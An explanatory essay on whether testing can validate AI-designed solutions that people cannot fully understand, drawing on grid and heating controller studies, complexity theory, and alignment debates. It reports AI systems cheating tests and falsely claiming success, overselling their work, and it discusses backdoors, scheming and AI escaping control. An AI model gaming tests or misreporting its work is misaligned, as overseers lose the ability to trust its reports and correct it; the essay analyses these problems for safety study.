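# Can testing validate solutions designed by AI that people do not fully understand?

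## What testing an AI's solution involves

AI systems now propose drug candidates, chip layouts, computer programs and methods for making other AI systems safer. Some of these proposals work for reasons that the people who asked for them cannot follow, but somebody must still decide whether to use them. People usually judge an unfamiliar thing by trying it and watching what happens. They disagree about whether that is good enough for a design that no person could have produced, partly because they often mean different activities by "testing" or "verification".

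### A controller that nobody can explain

Suppose an AI system designs a controller for a regional power grid. The controller reads the load on every transmission line and reroutes power when a line nears its limit. In simulation, it keeps the grid running longer than the current controller does. The engineers who must decide whether to install it can read all its code, but none of them can explain why it throws one switch and not another.

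The case is fictional but close to published research. Zetto, Schäfer and Huang (2026), in *Learning to Run Power Networks*, trained controllers on a simulated grid of 14 substations and 20 lines. A full run lasts 8,064 steps, or four weeks at five minutes a step, and ends early if the grid collapses. Without intervention, the grid lasted about a tenth of that time. At its peak, the best controller, which combines a neural network with a search through possible sequences of moves, kept the grid running for an average of 98.43% of the full run. The study compared it with other learned controllers and with doing nothing, but not with any grid operator's own controller, so the fictional engineers have a better result than the published one. Real grids also have thousands of nodes, and *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (2026) notes that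 real power systems still make little use of such controllers.

Engineers can try to extract an explanation from a controller they don't understand. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) describes a similar attempt on a grid of the same size. The researchers trained a neural network to run the grid, recorded its choices in stressed conditions, and fitted a decision tree to them. The tree is a chart of yes-or-no questions, small enough for an engineer to read, and it picked the network's preferred action in 78.3% of test states. It relied mostly on which lines and generators connect to which busbar (the common conductor inside a substation), whereas the network relied mostly on line loads. The tree also performed better, reaching the three-week limit in 59 of 100 trial runs, compared with 37 for the network. It is therefore a second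 controller rather than an explanation of the first. An operator would still have to either install the network without an explanation or check the tree as a new product.

### Kinds of checking

Generation means producing a candidate solution, and evaluation means judging, by any method, whether a candidate is good. In the grid case, the AI generated the controller and the engineers have to evaluate it. They might read the code, consult colleagues, prove a theorem about the controller or run it. Only running it counts as testing, which means using a solution in chosen conditions and observing the result. Testing has an advantage over reading the code, because an engineer who cannot follow the controller at all can still count blackouts.

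Verification is checking that a solution meets its specification, the explicit statement of what it must and must not do. Validation is establishing that the solution does what people need in the conditions where they will use it. If the specification requires the controller to keep every line below its thermal limit in a given set of simulated weeks, engineers can correctly verify that it does. The controller may still fail to do what the region needs, because the specification left something out or the simulated weeks did not resemble the real ones.

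A heating system in Germany shows how much a controller's results in simulation can differ from its results in use. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller for the heating network of a research factory. The controller was trained in a simulator by reinforcement learning, a method in which software improves by trial and error against a numerical reward. Engineers had calibrated the simulator on real data, and in a two-day check its totals for electrical and gas energy were within 6% and 5% of the factory's. The new controller compared with the factory's older rule-based controller as follows:

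| Measure | Simulation (90 days), rules | Simulation, AI | Factory (3 days), rules | Factory, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost (cents per kWh, lower is better) | 8.8 | 7.2 | 8.3 | 8.6 |
| Shortfall below target temperature (K, lower is better) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.5 |
| Energy efficiency (%, higher is better) | 69.7 | 72.1 | 74.7 | 72.4 |
| Mean runtime of the heat and power units (hours, higher is better) | 15.6 | 4.4 | 11.2 | 10.8 |
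| CO₂ emissions (g per kWh, lower is better) | 266.2 | 242.3 | 279.6 | 275.8 |

The AI controller outperformed the rule-based controller on four of five measures in simulation but did worse on four of five in the factory. The factory trial lasted only three days, and the two controllers started from different storage temperatures, so the small differences in cost and runtime may mean little. The temperature shortfall is harder to dismiss because it was more than three times as large under the AI controller, and the system's purpose is to supply heat.

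During the same three days, the controller ran a real heating network and stayed stable, with the old rules ready to take over whenever a storage tank left its permitted temperature range. This was a proof of concept, a small trial showing that a solution can work at least once. It does not show that the controller would be safe in wide use, which brings conditions that a small trial is unlikely to include. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* points out that standard reinforcement learning maximises average reward, which gives no hard guarantee against a catastrophic action during a rare grid disturbance. A regional controller would face storms, equipment failures and heatwaves over decades, and how many trouble-free weeks would justify trusting it in those conditions is a question for probability theory.

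### What a test needs

A test needs a specification and a test oracle, the standard term for any means of judging whether an observed result is right. The oracle may be a known answer, an alarm, a rival product or an expert's opinion.

A specification can be short. Aalto University's course materials *Software Engineering with AI Assistance* list four elements that matter most for small programming tasks: the input, the required behaviour, the constraints and the acceptance criteria. For the grid controller, the input would be the line loads and other measurements. The required behaviour would be to keep the region supplied, and the constraints would cover which switches the controller may throw and how long a line may run hot. The acceptance criteria would state which results count as a pass.

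Without acceptance criteria, the published figure of 98.43% is hard to use. The simulator provides a good oracle for survival, since it records whether and when the grid collapsed. But an average below 100% means that some runs ended in collapse. A grid operator has to decide whether that counts as a pass, while a research benchmark can leave the question open and simply rank the entrants.

Testing is equally hampered when the specification is clear but no one can tell whether the solution meets it. Suppose a grid controller must always choose the switching action that leaves the grid most robust for the following day. It splits a substation in two, and no engineer knows what the most robust action would have been. The old controller would have acted differently, but the new one is being considered because it outperforms the old, so an oracle that compares the two would mark every improvement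 as a fault.

Even with both in place, a test can pass a bad solution. In one of the runs that Dmitruka and Freivalds plotted, their decision tree kept the grid running to the end but briefly drove a line to more than 1.2 times its rated load. The simulator allows short overloads, so an oracle that checks only survival would pass this run, though an engineer who has to replace overheated cable might reject it. Zetto and colleagues also rewarded only survival when training their best controller. They found that the controller lasted 7,937 steps at its peak with this reward, compared with 4,484 with a composite reward that had several goals. The easiest goal to train for may therefore be narrower than what the operator needs.

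### Crisp and fuzzy tasks

For some tasks, a specification and an oracle take little work to produce. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) places research tasks on a spectrum from crisp to fuzzy, a distinction taken from a 2024 essay by the AI researcher Jan Leike. Crisp tasks, such as proving a mathematical result or writing the code for an experiment, have clear success criteria on which experts agree. Fuzzy tasks lack such criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the outcome. The paper's examples of fuzzy tasks are identifying the objects in an image and deciding what a research paper implies.

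A fuzzy task can be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, though few could write down the rule they use. Fuzzy tasks become a problem when human judgement is systematically wrong, and Bowkis and colleagues find many such cases in the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists, for example, widely accepted without good evidence that a medium called the luminiferous aether carried light waves, until experiments eventually showed they were wrong.

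*benchmarking real work*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, describes two causes of fuzziness: either nobody has made the goal clear, or the goal is clear but people cannot easily check whether anyone has reached it. These correspond to the two things a test needs, a specification and an oracle (a way to judge the result). "Keep the grid safe" lacks a specification. "Minimise the chance of a major blackout over the next thirty years" has one, but no oracle will give a result before the thirty years are up.

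Most real decisions involve both crisp and fuzzy questions. Before installing the controller, the engineers have to answer the crisp question of whether it survived 8,064 simulated steps and the fuzzy question of whether those steps resemble the region's future. Bowkis and colleagues see the same mixture in automated red teaming, the use of AI to provoke another AI system into misbehaving. Somebody has to choose which behaviours to look for and how to interpret the results, so the task is less crisp than it looks.

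### Three meanings of "harder to evaluate"

People often say that solutions get harder to evaluate as AI improves. They may mean that each solution takes more effort to check, that checkers miss more errors, or that each missed error does more harm.

The effort testing takes is the easiest part to measure. Osano (2026), in *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on AI in university mathematics, observes that some checks on a machine's work take little, bounded effort, while others demand nearly the competence needed to do the work. Osano calls all of this "verification", a much wider use of the word than checking against a specification. A student can check an integral by differentiating it, but judging whether a model's assumptions suit the problem takes someone who could have built the model. For tasks used to measure AI systems, *benchmarking real work* suggests a rough budget in which grading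 one attempt should cost about 5% of what it costs a person to do the task.

A checker can also spend the same hours as before and catch fewer errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training on human approval pushes an AI system towards whatever scores well on a check, including faults that the check misses, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be ones that reviewers overlook. AI systems may also err in ways that people would not think to look for. For instance, an AI system doing research might give a test file a name that reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. This argument describes a mechanism but does not establish how large the effect is.

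How much harm a missed error causes depends on where people use the solution. When the heating controller underperformed in the research factory, the water was a few degrees too cool, and the old control rules were available as a backup. A comparable fault in a regional grid could cause one power line after another to fail.

The effort spent on testing, the share of faults missed, and the damage from each missed fault can each change without the others. A fluent explanation from the AI might halve the hours engineers spend on each controller but also make them less careful, so that they miss more faults. Installing a controller in ten regions instead of one, after identical tests, multiplies the damage from each missed fault without changing the effort or the share of faults missed.

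### The solution and its maker

Testing the grid controller is different from testing the AI that designed it, just as a drug trial tests the drug and not the chemist who developed it. This is true even though the controller may itself be a neural network, and so also an AI. The engineers need to know whether this controller will keep this region supplied, and it may be better or worse than its designer's general ability suggests.

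An AI's character matters when engineers trust the AI instead of checking what it made. Suppose the AI delivers the controller with a report that it simulated the failure of each line on its own and found no overload. The AI's character doesn't matter if the engineers rerun the simulations, but it is most of their evidence if they lack the time and accept the report.

An AI's reports about its own work call for caution. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, a post from April 2026, describes AI systems that oversell their work, play down problems and claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger and harder tasks. That is one author's experience, but developers have reported similar behavior on coding tasks that were impossible to complete. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' figures showing that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests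 45% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed success in 29% of samples. Impossible tasks are an extreme case, and the rates should not carry over to routine work. Still, engineers who ask for a controller better than any person could design do not know in advance whether the request is possible.

### Four views

There are roughly four views on whether people can evaluate such a controller well enough to use it. Some hold that checking a solution is generally easier than finding one, so people can judge work they could not have done. Leike (2022) bases a research strategy on this view in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Others hold that people cannot foresee what a design superior to their own will do, and so cannot know which tests would expose its faults. Those who look to medicine and engineering hold that people can use well-run trials and regulation to approve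 a solution that nobody understands. Still others would replace testing with a machine-checkable mathematical proof, supplied by the AI, that its design meets the specification.

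## The view that checking a solution is easier than finding one

People often judge work that they could not have done. A football fan can tell which team is winning, and a buyer with no training in electronics can choose between two phones. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, treats such cases as examples of a general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. His plan for alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend, depends on this principle because AI systems would produce most of the research and people would evaluate it. If judging a piece of research took as much skill and effort as doing it, the plan would not make people's work any easier.

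### Leike's evidence

Leike draws on examples from games, consumer products, jobs, academic research and formal problems in computer science. He expects any game worth watching to fit the principle, because spectators must be able to tell who is ahead, while playing well must be hard enough for the best players to stand out. Products fit it when buyers can compare them. Buyers of nutritional supplements can't, because only a laboratory can measure what a pill contains, and Leike observes that low-quality products are often widespread in such markets when regulation is weak. Companies have to spend less effort judging their employees' work than the employees spend doing it. If these limited appraisals carried no information, he argues, promotions and firings would be random, and companies that skipped appraisals would outcompete the rest.

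Academic research is harder to judge, but Leike estimates that reviewing a paper for NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, takes only 12 hours (four reviewers spending three hours each), while writing one takes over 1,000. When the conference gave the same papers to two committees, the two committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time. Leike finds this impressive, given that reviewing took about a hundredth of the effort.

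But the 77% agreement needs to be compared with chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, both would reject 56.25% and both would accept 6.25%, so they would agree on 62.5%. On that assumption, the reviews did carry information, but less than one might infer from the 77% alone. Two committees can also agree and both be wrong, as nineteenth-century physicists were about the ether. The experiment is decent evidence that a short review beats guessing, but it doesn't measure how many flawed papers both committees would accept.

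Leike accepts that none of this proves that alignment research is easier to evaluate than to do. He adds that if evaluation isn't easier, purely human research is in trouble too, because a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else that the solution worked. That is a fair point about the stakes, but it isn't evidence that evaluation is easy. People can also be convinced too easily and adopt a bad solution. In *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Leike (2024) still held that the principle applies to alignment research.

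The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a broader claim in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who doubts that people could check an advanced AI's proposals. Christiano thinks this doubt fits badly with practical experience of research and development, where verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". (He and most others in this debate use "verification" for checking of any kind.) He lists this among other disagreements, mostly without argument, so how persuasive it is depends on whether readers recognise it from their own work, as many will. A chemist, for example, may search for a catalyst for years and then measure its effect in a day.

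People can also make checking easier by preparing for it. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei observes that an answer key makes any proposed answer to a competition maths problem trivial to check, and that a thorough set of test cases lets a programmer check code without reading through it. He expects AI to improve fastest on tasks with quick and reliable checks, because developers can use the results for training. If he is right, AI will produce many of its designs in fields where people already have good ways to judge them.

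Wei's own examples suggest some caution. He writes that any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram is working properly, though a team of engineers needs years to write it. But a layperson can only see that photographs load, not whether strangers can read private messages. Wei also lists tasks where checking a solution takes longer than proposing one. For example, it is easy to recommend that everyone eat only bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether the diet improves people's health.

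### P, NP and a small factoring problem

The formal part of Leike's case rests on a conjecture about how much work computers need to do. Suppose someone wants to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. The obvious method is to divide 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, 3 and 5. This succeeds on the 23rd prime, 83, which goes into 8,051 exactly 97 times. Checking that answer takes one multiplication.

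The gap between finding a number's factors and checking them widens quickly as numbers get longer. Every two extra digits make the range of possible divisors ten times as wide, while checking by multiplication takes only slightly more work. Better methods than trial division exist, but they don't close the gap, and internet security depends on it. Cook (2024) writes in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* that for the product of two 1,000-digit primes, checking the factors takes a split second, while finding them is practically impossible.

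Computer scientists make the idea exact with yes-or-no questions, such as "Does the number N have a divisor between 2 and k?" A question belongs to the class P if some algorithm always answers it within a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as n² or n³ for an input n digits long. It belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate, a short piece of evidence that an algorithm can check within a similar limit. When N is 8,051 and k is 90, the answer is "yes" and 83 is a certificate. Every question in P is also in NP, because a checker can ignore the certificate and work out the answer. Most computer scientists believe that NP also contains questions outside P, a conjecture written P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved or disproved it.

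A proof of the conjecture would show that at least one question whose "yes" answers are quick to check has no fast algorithm that is right on every input. Satisfiability would be one such question, because a fast algorithm for it would yield one for everything in NP. It asks whether some setting of a row of on-off switches meets every condition on a list, and checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the list. Factoring might still have a fast algorithm. The proof would also concern only the worst inputs, so most inputs that people meet in practice could still be easy.

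NP is also one-sided, because it requires a certificate only when the answer is "yes". A person can confirm that a solution exists by looking at one, but when the claim is that none exists, Cook asks, "how do you know whether you've looked hard enough?" If no setting of the switches meets all the conditions, nobody knows of a kind of short certificate that would always show it.

### Wentworth's halting example

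John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that people read too much into P ≠ NP. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so the conjecture compares checking with finding only for those problems and does not show how common they are. A reply supporting Wentworth adds that people tend to outsource jobs whose results are easy to judge, so their experience of delegating makes checking seem easier than it generally is. This is also a problem for Christiano's appeal to experience, because research and development may favour projects with measurable success.

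As a counterexample, Wentworth offers the task of writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops. This is trivial, since the program can print a word and stop. But no program can correctly determine, for every possible program, whether it halts. Alan Turing proved this in 1936, and the core of the argument is a contradiction. If such a checker existed, a programmer could write a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of the answer, looping forever if the answer is "halts" and stopping if it is "runs forever". Either answer would be wrong, so the checker cannot exist.

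Wentworth's example is correct, but it compares unequal tasks. The programmer has to write only one program and can choose one that is easy to understand, while the checker has to judge any program that anybody might write. As several commenters pointed out, the program that prints a word and stops is also trivial to check.

One commenter proposed a better example. It is easy to produce a number that is the product of exactly two primes, for instance by multiplying 83 by 97. Somebody who receives only the result, 8,051, must factor it to confirm this, which is infeasible when the primes are large. But the check is easy if the maker also supplies the factors. How hard a solution is to check therefore depends partly on what its maker supplies with it, and another commenter thought that Wentworth had missed this. In complexity theory, verifying an answer means checking the evidence for it, so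 a maker who claims that a program halts but gives no argument has not supplied anything to verify.

### Rejecting what nobody can check

One reply under Wentworth's post suggests that a customer who receives a solution that is hard to check can ask for one that clearly meets the requirement. If someone asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall and gets one that is 6.0000001 inches tall, checking it takes special instruments and some agreement on what "tall" means. The customer can avoid this by asking for a taller pile. Similarly, a program that searches ordinary arithmetic for a contradiction, and stops only if it finds one, may or may not halt. A customer who asked for a program that halts can reject it and ask for one that obviously does.

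The rule works when customers know that they can't tell, but fails when they feel sure and are mistaken. A maker who wants to deceive them will look for those cases. One of Wentworth's defenders made this objection. Similarly, a commenter under *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, a later post by Wentworth, argued that solutions that leave a reviewer unsure are not very risky, because the reviewer can ask for an explanation or a simpler version, and that the risky ones are those where the reviewer overlooks something. The commenter expected such cases to be rare with a good reviewer, but gave no figures.

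Even when the rule works, people lose something by following it, and with a design that nobody understands they may lose the whole benefit. *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* gives an example. Fast statistical tests can show that a number is almost certainly prime, and an AI that uses one can explain how it works, so people can accept the result. But an AI might instead have a reliable intuition that a certain number is prime and be unable to explain or support it. If the AI wrote code that relied on this intuition, Leike would throw the code away, because the evaluator can't tell whether the intuition is right or the AI is trying to slip in a bug. He accepts that people would then have to run slower code or do the task themselves, and he thinks that alignment research could bear such a loss.

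This would be harder for the engineers with the grid controller, who want it because it makes better choices than they can explain. If they demand a reason for every switch it throws, they will reject it. They can keep it only if they accept some other kind of evidence, such as its record in simulation, and then they need to know how far to trust that evidence.

### Confirming one flaw and ruling out all of them

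Part of the exchange under Wentworth's post concerns how reliable a check has to be. One of his defenders argued that reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers are free to miss things. If missing an error carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review. Someone replied that nobody would then be competent to write a paper either, and that delegating work to AI requires only a meaningful chance of catching a fault. Whether that chance is enough depends on how much damage a missed fault would do. A company that catches a fifth of padded expense claims may deter the rest, but if a review catches a fifth of the faults in a grid controller, the region's grid still runs with the other four-fifths.

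The two sides came closest to agreeing about software security. The optimistic commenter conceded that checking whether an arbitrary program is secure is much harder than writing a secure one, because an attacker can hide a weakness in a single place while a defender has to search everywhere. But the commenter argued that once somebody points out a weakness, a developer can usually confirm it quickly. If the developer can't follow the explanation, the person who found the weakness can demonstrate it by attacking the program. Some results of the Underhanded C contest, in which programmers write harmful code that looks innocent, seemed to support this argument. By the commenter's account, laypeople could quickly recognise the tricks once somebody pointed them out. The hope that AI critics could help human judges rests on weaknesses being easier to confirm than to find.

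A sceptic replied that people would mostly fail to notice flaws too subtle to confirm even after an explanation, so a lack of known examples proves little. The optimist had a good answer: researchers could look for intermediate cases, such as flaws that might take one, ten or a hundred hours to confirm. They could count these in areas where an experiment eventually shows whether a flaw is real, but neither side produced such a count.

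Another commenter raised a more basic problem. Suppose an AI points out a flaw, the developers fix it, and the AI points out another. Although each step is easy to check, the developers never learn that the code does exactly what they want, however long the process runs. Confirming a flaw shows that at least one existed, but to decide to use the code, the developers need some assurance about the flaws that nobody has found.

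NP has the same one-sidedness. One commenter described the claim that a plan contains no hidden message as "co-NPish", after the class of questions whose "no" answers have short certificates. Somebody who finds a message can reveal it and show how to decode it, but if there is no message, the plan alone won't make that easy to confirm. The engineers have a similar problem in checking whether their controller will keep the grid running under every pattern of weather and equipment failure. One pattern that causes a collapse is a certificate for "no", since anyone can replay it in the simulator, but a thousand patterns without a collapse show only that the controller survives those thousand.

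Some claims about every possible case do have short certificates. Suppose we want to make x + y as large as possible while keeping x + 2y at most 4 and 2x + y at most 5. Choosing x = 2 and y = 1 gives a total of 3. Adding the two limits gives 3x + 3y ≤ 9, so x + y ≤ 3, which proves that no choice can do better without our having to try the infinitely many others. This is a small example of linear programming, and Cook notes that for such problems a phone may be able to check an answer that only a powerful computer could find. Certificates also exist for prime numbers, even though "this number is prime" is a claim about every smaller number that might divide it.

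The claim that checking is easier than finding therefore holds where a short certificate exists. When the claim to be checked is that something exists, the certificate can often be the thing itself, such as a factor, a switch setting that meets every condition, or a storm that defeats the controller. A claim that no input causes harm has a short certificate only if the problem has a special structure that provides one, as the two limits did for the factory. A large neural network that runs a power grid has no such obvious structure, though advocates of machine-checked proof hope that AI could build designs that have one.

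All this assumes that somebody can write down what counts as harm. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth extends his doubts about checking to most of the goods in his house, and a commenter replied that most real-world problems lie outside NP because nobody can specify how to check a solution. One of the commenter's examples is a product built by 100 workers that fails if any of them makes a mistake. The product launches once and fails, and the worker who made one connector can't tell, even afterwards, whether the connector was at fault. Another example is choosing the refrigerator that best serves a person's long-term values. A different commenter objected to calling such problems "outside NP", since complexity theory covers only problems that somebody can state as a computation, and nobody could describe a procedure for choosing that refrigerator even with unlimited computing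 power. On either view, P ≠ NP has no bearing on whether people can judge fuzzy tasks.

### Leike's exceptions

Leike does not claim that evaluation is always easier. For example, writing one's own signature is easier than judging whether a signature is genuine. Similarly, anyone can encrypt a picture of a dog, but someone who sees only the encrypted data will struggle to tell that it shows a dog. The person who encrypted the picture could settle the question by sharing the key, much as someone who multiplied two numbers to get 8,051 could share those numbers.

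Leike worries more about solutions built to mislead the evaluator. Go programs that play better than any person still lose to simple tricks, because an opponent can steer them into positions they misjudge. His hypothetical example from alignment research is a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes an AI model misbehave. Training a model involves random numbers, and somebody who secretly controls them can plant a backdoor without changing anything else. An evaluator who doesn't know this is possible could read the training code and miss an important flaw. Leike suggests that such solutions may still be easier to evaluate than to generate, but he doesn't rely on this.

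Leike also leaves open how much easier evaluation is when people can't get feedback from the real world. Programmers normally check code by running it. If the code might contain a trojan, a harmful function in disguise, or might escape the closed environment meant to contain it, somebody has to review it carefully first. No general method can do this for every program, because Rice's theorem shows that no procedure can decide for all programs whether they have a given behaviour, unless every program has it or none does. He thinks that rewriting the code from scratch could then be easier than finding a flaw hidden in it, but engineers who could not have designed their controller do not have that option.

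## The view that people cannot foresee what a superior design will do

Leike's plan requires people to judge research that they could not have done. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks they will fail at this once an AI is powerful enough to be worth asking for such research. He argues this in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) to kill everyone. His employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), hosts the list on its website. Much of it concerns AI systems that deceive people or escape their control, but points 28 to 30 cover problems he expects even with an AI that did not try to deceive anyone.

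### Yudkowsky's argument

Those three points amount to the following argument:

1. The AI searches among options that people do not consider, so they cannot go through all its possibilities in their heads.
2. Its plans take effect through the real world, which people only partly understand.
3. A plan that achieves something people cannot yet do relies on at least one fact they do not know, namely that these actions lead to this result.
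4. If people could trace all the effects of the AI's plan in advance, the AI would be no better than they are in that field.
5. So people cannot tell, by inspecting a plan better than their own, whether its consequences will be good.

Yudkowsky's version of the fourth premise is stronger. He writes that an AI whose plans people could fully trace would be much weaker than people, because nobody could fully trace even the plans of an equally clever human who was trying to fool them. He has in mind very ambitious plans that he calls "pivotal acts", which would stop everyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His example, which he does not advocate, is destroying all GPUs, the chips on which AI runs. He concludes that there is no pivotal act that people could check first and then safely carry out.

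Eight members of the alignment team at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, gave their views on the whole list in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* (2022). One of the claims they agreed with most was that an AI searches options people can't foresee. They were divided on the claim that no checkable plan is powerful enough. One respondent rejected it on the grounds that verification is easier than generation, and another because of the idea of a pivotal act. The team warned that its members often accepted a point as stated but disagreed about how much risk followed from it.

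The fourth premise is the easiest to attack. A weak chess player who would never have found a forced checkmate in five moves can play through every reply once a stronger player shows them the line. Similarly, someone who could not factor a large number can check proposed factors by multiplying them. People can therefore completely trace some plans that they could not have produced.

Yudkowsky could answer that everybody knows the rules of chess and arithmetic, while his argument concerns plans that act on the real world. That seems right, but his argument then depends mostly on the second premise, and how much people understand varies from one field to another. He accepts something like this when he writes that a superintelligence might be unable to beat a person at tic-tac-toe. People understand a power grid less fully than tic-tac-toe but better than the world at large. Engineers know the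 physics of current in a line very well, but they know less about next winter's storms or which transformer is about to fail.

### The air conditioner

Point 36 of the MIRI list gives an example of a design that people can see in full without understanding it. If people in the thirteenth century received a correct drawing of an air conditioner, they could study every pipe and still not know why the air comes out cold.

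The machine works because a fluid's temperature changes with its pressure. A pump compresses a gas, which heats it, and the gas then gives up heat outdoors and turns to liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow opening into a region of low pressure, where it evaporates, becomes very cold and takes heat from the room. A reader who doesn't know the physical law relating temperature to pressure sees only a pump pushing fluid round a loop, and a more detailed drawing would not help.

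*Cognitive uncontainability*, an article on the explanatory website Arbital, gives a similar example of "strong cognitive uncontainability", in which an agent knows facts that people don't and can use them to form strategies that people would not recognise in advance as successful. People in the eleventh century could have understood cooling a house with water from a nearby river, but not a sketch of an air conditioner if nobody ran the machine or explained it to them.

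That proviso matters a lot because if the owners of the drawing build the machine and switch it on, they will feel cold air within minutes. Holding a hand in front of the vent is a good enough test. The example shows that inspection can fail completely for a design that would pass a simple test.

The example is less reassuring about side effects. For decades, many refrigerators and air conditioners contained chlorofluorocarbons, and chemists did not work out until the 1970s that these gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. Owners could check the cooling with a thermometer, but the harm came through a part of the world that nobody had thought to measure, as Yudkowsky's second premise would lead one to expect.

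### From unpredictable steps to unpredictable results

Yudkowsky's conclusion is about inspection. One of his earlier essays, *Belief in Intelligence*, suggests that people may still be able to know how an AI's plan will turn out. He observes that he can't predict which moves the chess champion Garry Kasparov will make, but can confidently predict that Kasparov will beat a weaker player. He finds it remarkable that somebody can foresee the outcome of a process without foreseeing any of the steps. A commenter under *Seq Rerun Belief in Intelligence*, a later discussion of the essay, thought this was less remarkable than it sounds, because nobody can predict a single toss of a fair coin but anyone can predict that about half of many tosses will be heads.

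The prediction about Kasparov depends on knowing that he is good at chess and wants to win, so the same reasoning would not work for an AI whose abilities were clear but whose goals were uncertain. The prediction about the coin requires no assumption about goals, only a record of similar tosses. Engineers can use a grid controller's record in the same way, as long as future weeks resemble the recorded ones.

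They can also try to limit the harm without predicting the controller's behaviour. To install it safely, they only need to know that nothing it does will cause a disaster. A protective relay disconnects a line when the current gets too high, whatever the controller's objective, and the research factory's old heating rules protected its storage tanks in much the same way.

Such limits work only for harms that somebody has thought of and can detect in time. They can also interfere with each other. When a relay disconnects one line, the current shifts to others, so a device that prevents overheating may help a blackout spread. One respondent in *DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* agreed strongly with Yudkowsky that people can't judge an output's consequences by looking at it, especially where the consequences are hard to observe or to trace to a cause. A controller that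 wore out circuit breakers five years early might be an example. Another respondent mostly agreed, but thought that people might be able to evaluate the AI's reasoning instead.

The argument is therefore a strong case against approving a superior design by inspection alone. It is much weaker against measuring the design's results or limiting the damage it can do, unless the first serious failure would leave nobody alive to learn from it, as Yudkowsky believes would happen with a dangerous AI.

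### Wentworth's household goods

Yudkowsky's argument is about AI that surpasses people. Wentworth thinks that people already fail to judge much simpler things, made by other people. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, he considers the keyboard, chair, carpet and water bottle he has bought. He expects that if he thoroughly researched one at random, he would usually find a flaw that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to fix. Because he didn't notice the flaw when he bought the item, it didn't affect the sale, and the manufacturer had no reason to spend money on removing it.

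His clearest example is a sore neck. He has often sat at a desk for a long time with the screen at a bad height, without noticing that he was tilting his head to see it. The pain came later, and he had to investigate before he connected it with the furniture. He expects that people who delegate alignment research to AI will similarly get work that is good in the ways they notice and bad in ways they don't know to look for.

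Several commenters thought that the goods in Wentworth's house supported the opposite conclusion. One pointed out that he could tell that a water bottle was watertight, or that a pepper grinder ground pepper, without knowing how to make either. Another said that hidden flaws in a refrigerator mattered only if building a better refrigerator from scratch was easier than noticing them. This commenter argued that the dispute was over whether checking is easier than making, but Wentworth had attacked the claim that checking is easy. A third observed that a buyer wants to end up better off and can be content with a product that unlimited research would improve.

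These are good replies if the question is whether delegation is worthwhile on average. Wentworth accepts that buyers can easily outsource any property they can easily check, such as having a backrest, but he objects that those properties rarely include everything that matters. One commenter accused him of moving from "some properties are hard to verify" to "all the important ones are". He answered that, for AI, one property that people can't check is enough to block the plan if their survival depends on it. He suggested three: whether the AI is strategically deceptive, whether it builds another AI, and whether it extends concepts such as "human" and "dead" to new cases the way people do.

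The reply was that deception takes many forms, some of which people can detect, so each check provides some evidence about the rest. Another participant guessed that the optimist gave this approach a better than 30% chance of preventing disaster and that Wentworth gave it less than 5%. Nobody offered evidence for either figure. The optimist then conceded that the chance was "pretty low" at the present level of understanding, but thought that developers could at least use signs of deception to decide when to stop.

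One commenter in the thread suggested that consumer goods are misleading examples because their harms take years to appear, while a programmer can test code in minutes. An engineer with 45 years' experience replied that many technical ideas, including supersonic passenger aircraft and hydrogenated vegetable oil, had looked good until they reached the market, and that their flaws sometimes took decades to discover. He added that his own designs rarely behaved as he expected in the real world.

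Wentworth's claim about most goods is also largely anecdotal. He says it could be tested, but that doing so would be expensive because it would require investigating many products. One reader who had looked into pens thought the claim held for them.

Wentworth guesses that the engineers who design these products often know exactly what is wrong with them. By his account, most of the software engineers he knows at large technology companies will readily explain how bad their own software is and which incentives keep it that way. If so, a testing laboratory or a regulator could partly cure the buyer's ignorance by making the engineers' knowledge public. With the grid controller, there may be no such engineer. Perhaps only the AI could know about the defect, and it might not know either.

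### Bowkis and colleagues on errors without sabotage

Bowkis and colleagues, at the UK government's AI Security Institute, examine a plan close to Leike's. Each generation of AI helps people do the safety research on the next, slightly more capable one, and people hand over more of the work as the AI improves. At every step, somebody has to produce an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of the probability that the next AI is not scheming (strategically pursuing a hidden goal). The estimate has to be well calibrated, and the risk of scheming has to be low.

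The paper argues that even with honest effort, people could end up confident and wrong, because a safety assessment depends on at least two tasks where human judgement is unreliable. The plan could also fail because the AI sabotages the research, or because nobody finds a solution and everyone knows it, but the paper sets those possibilities aside.

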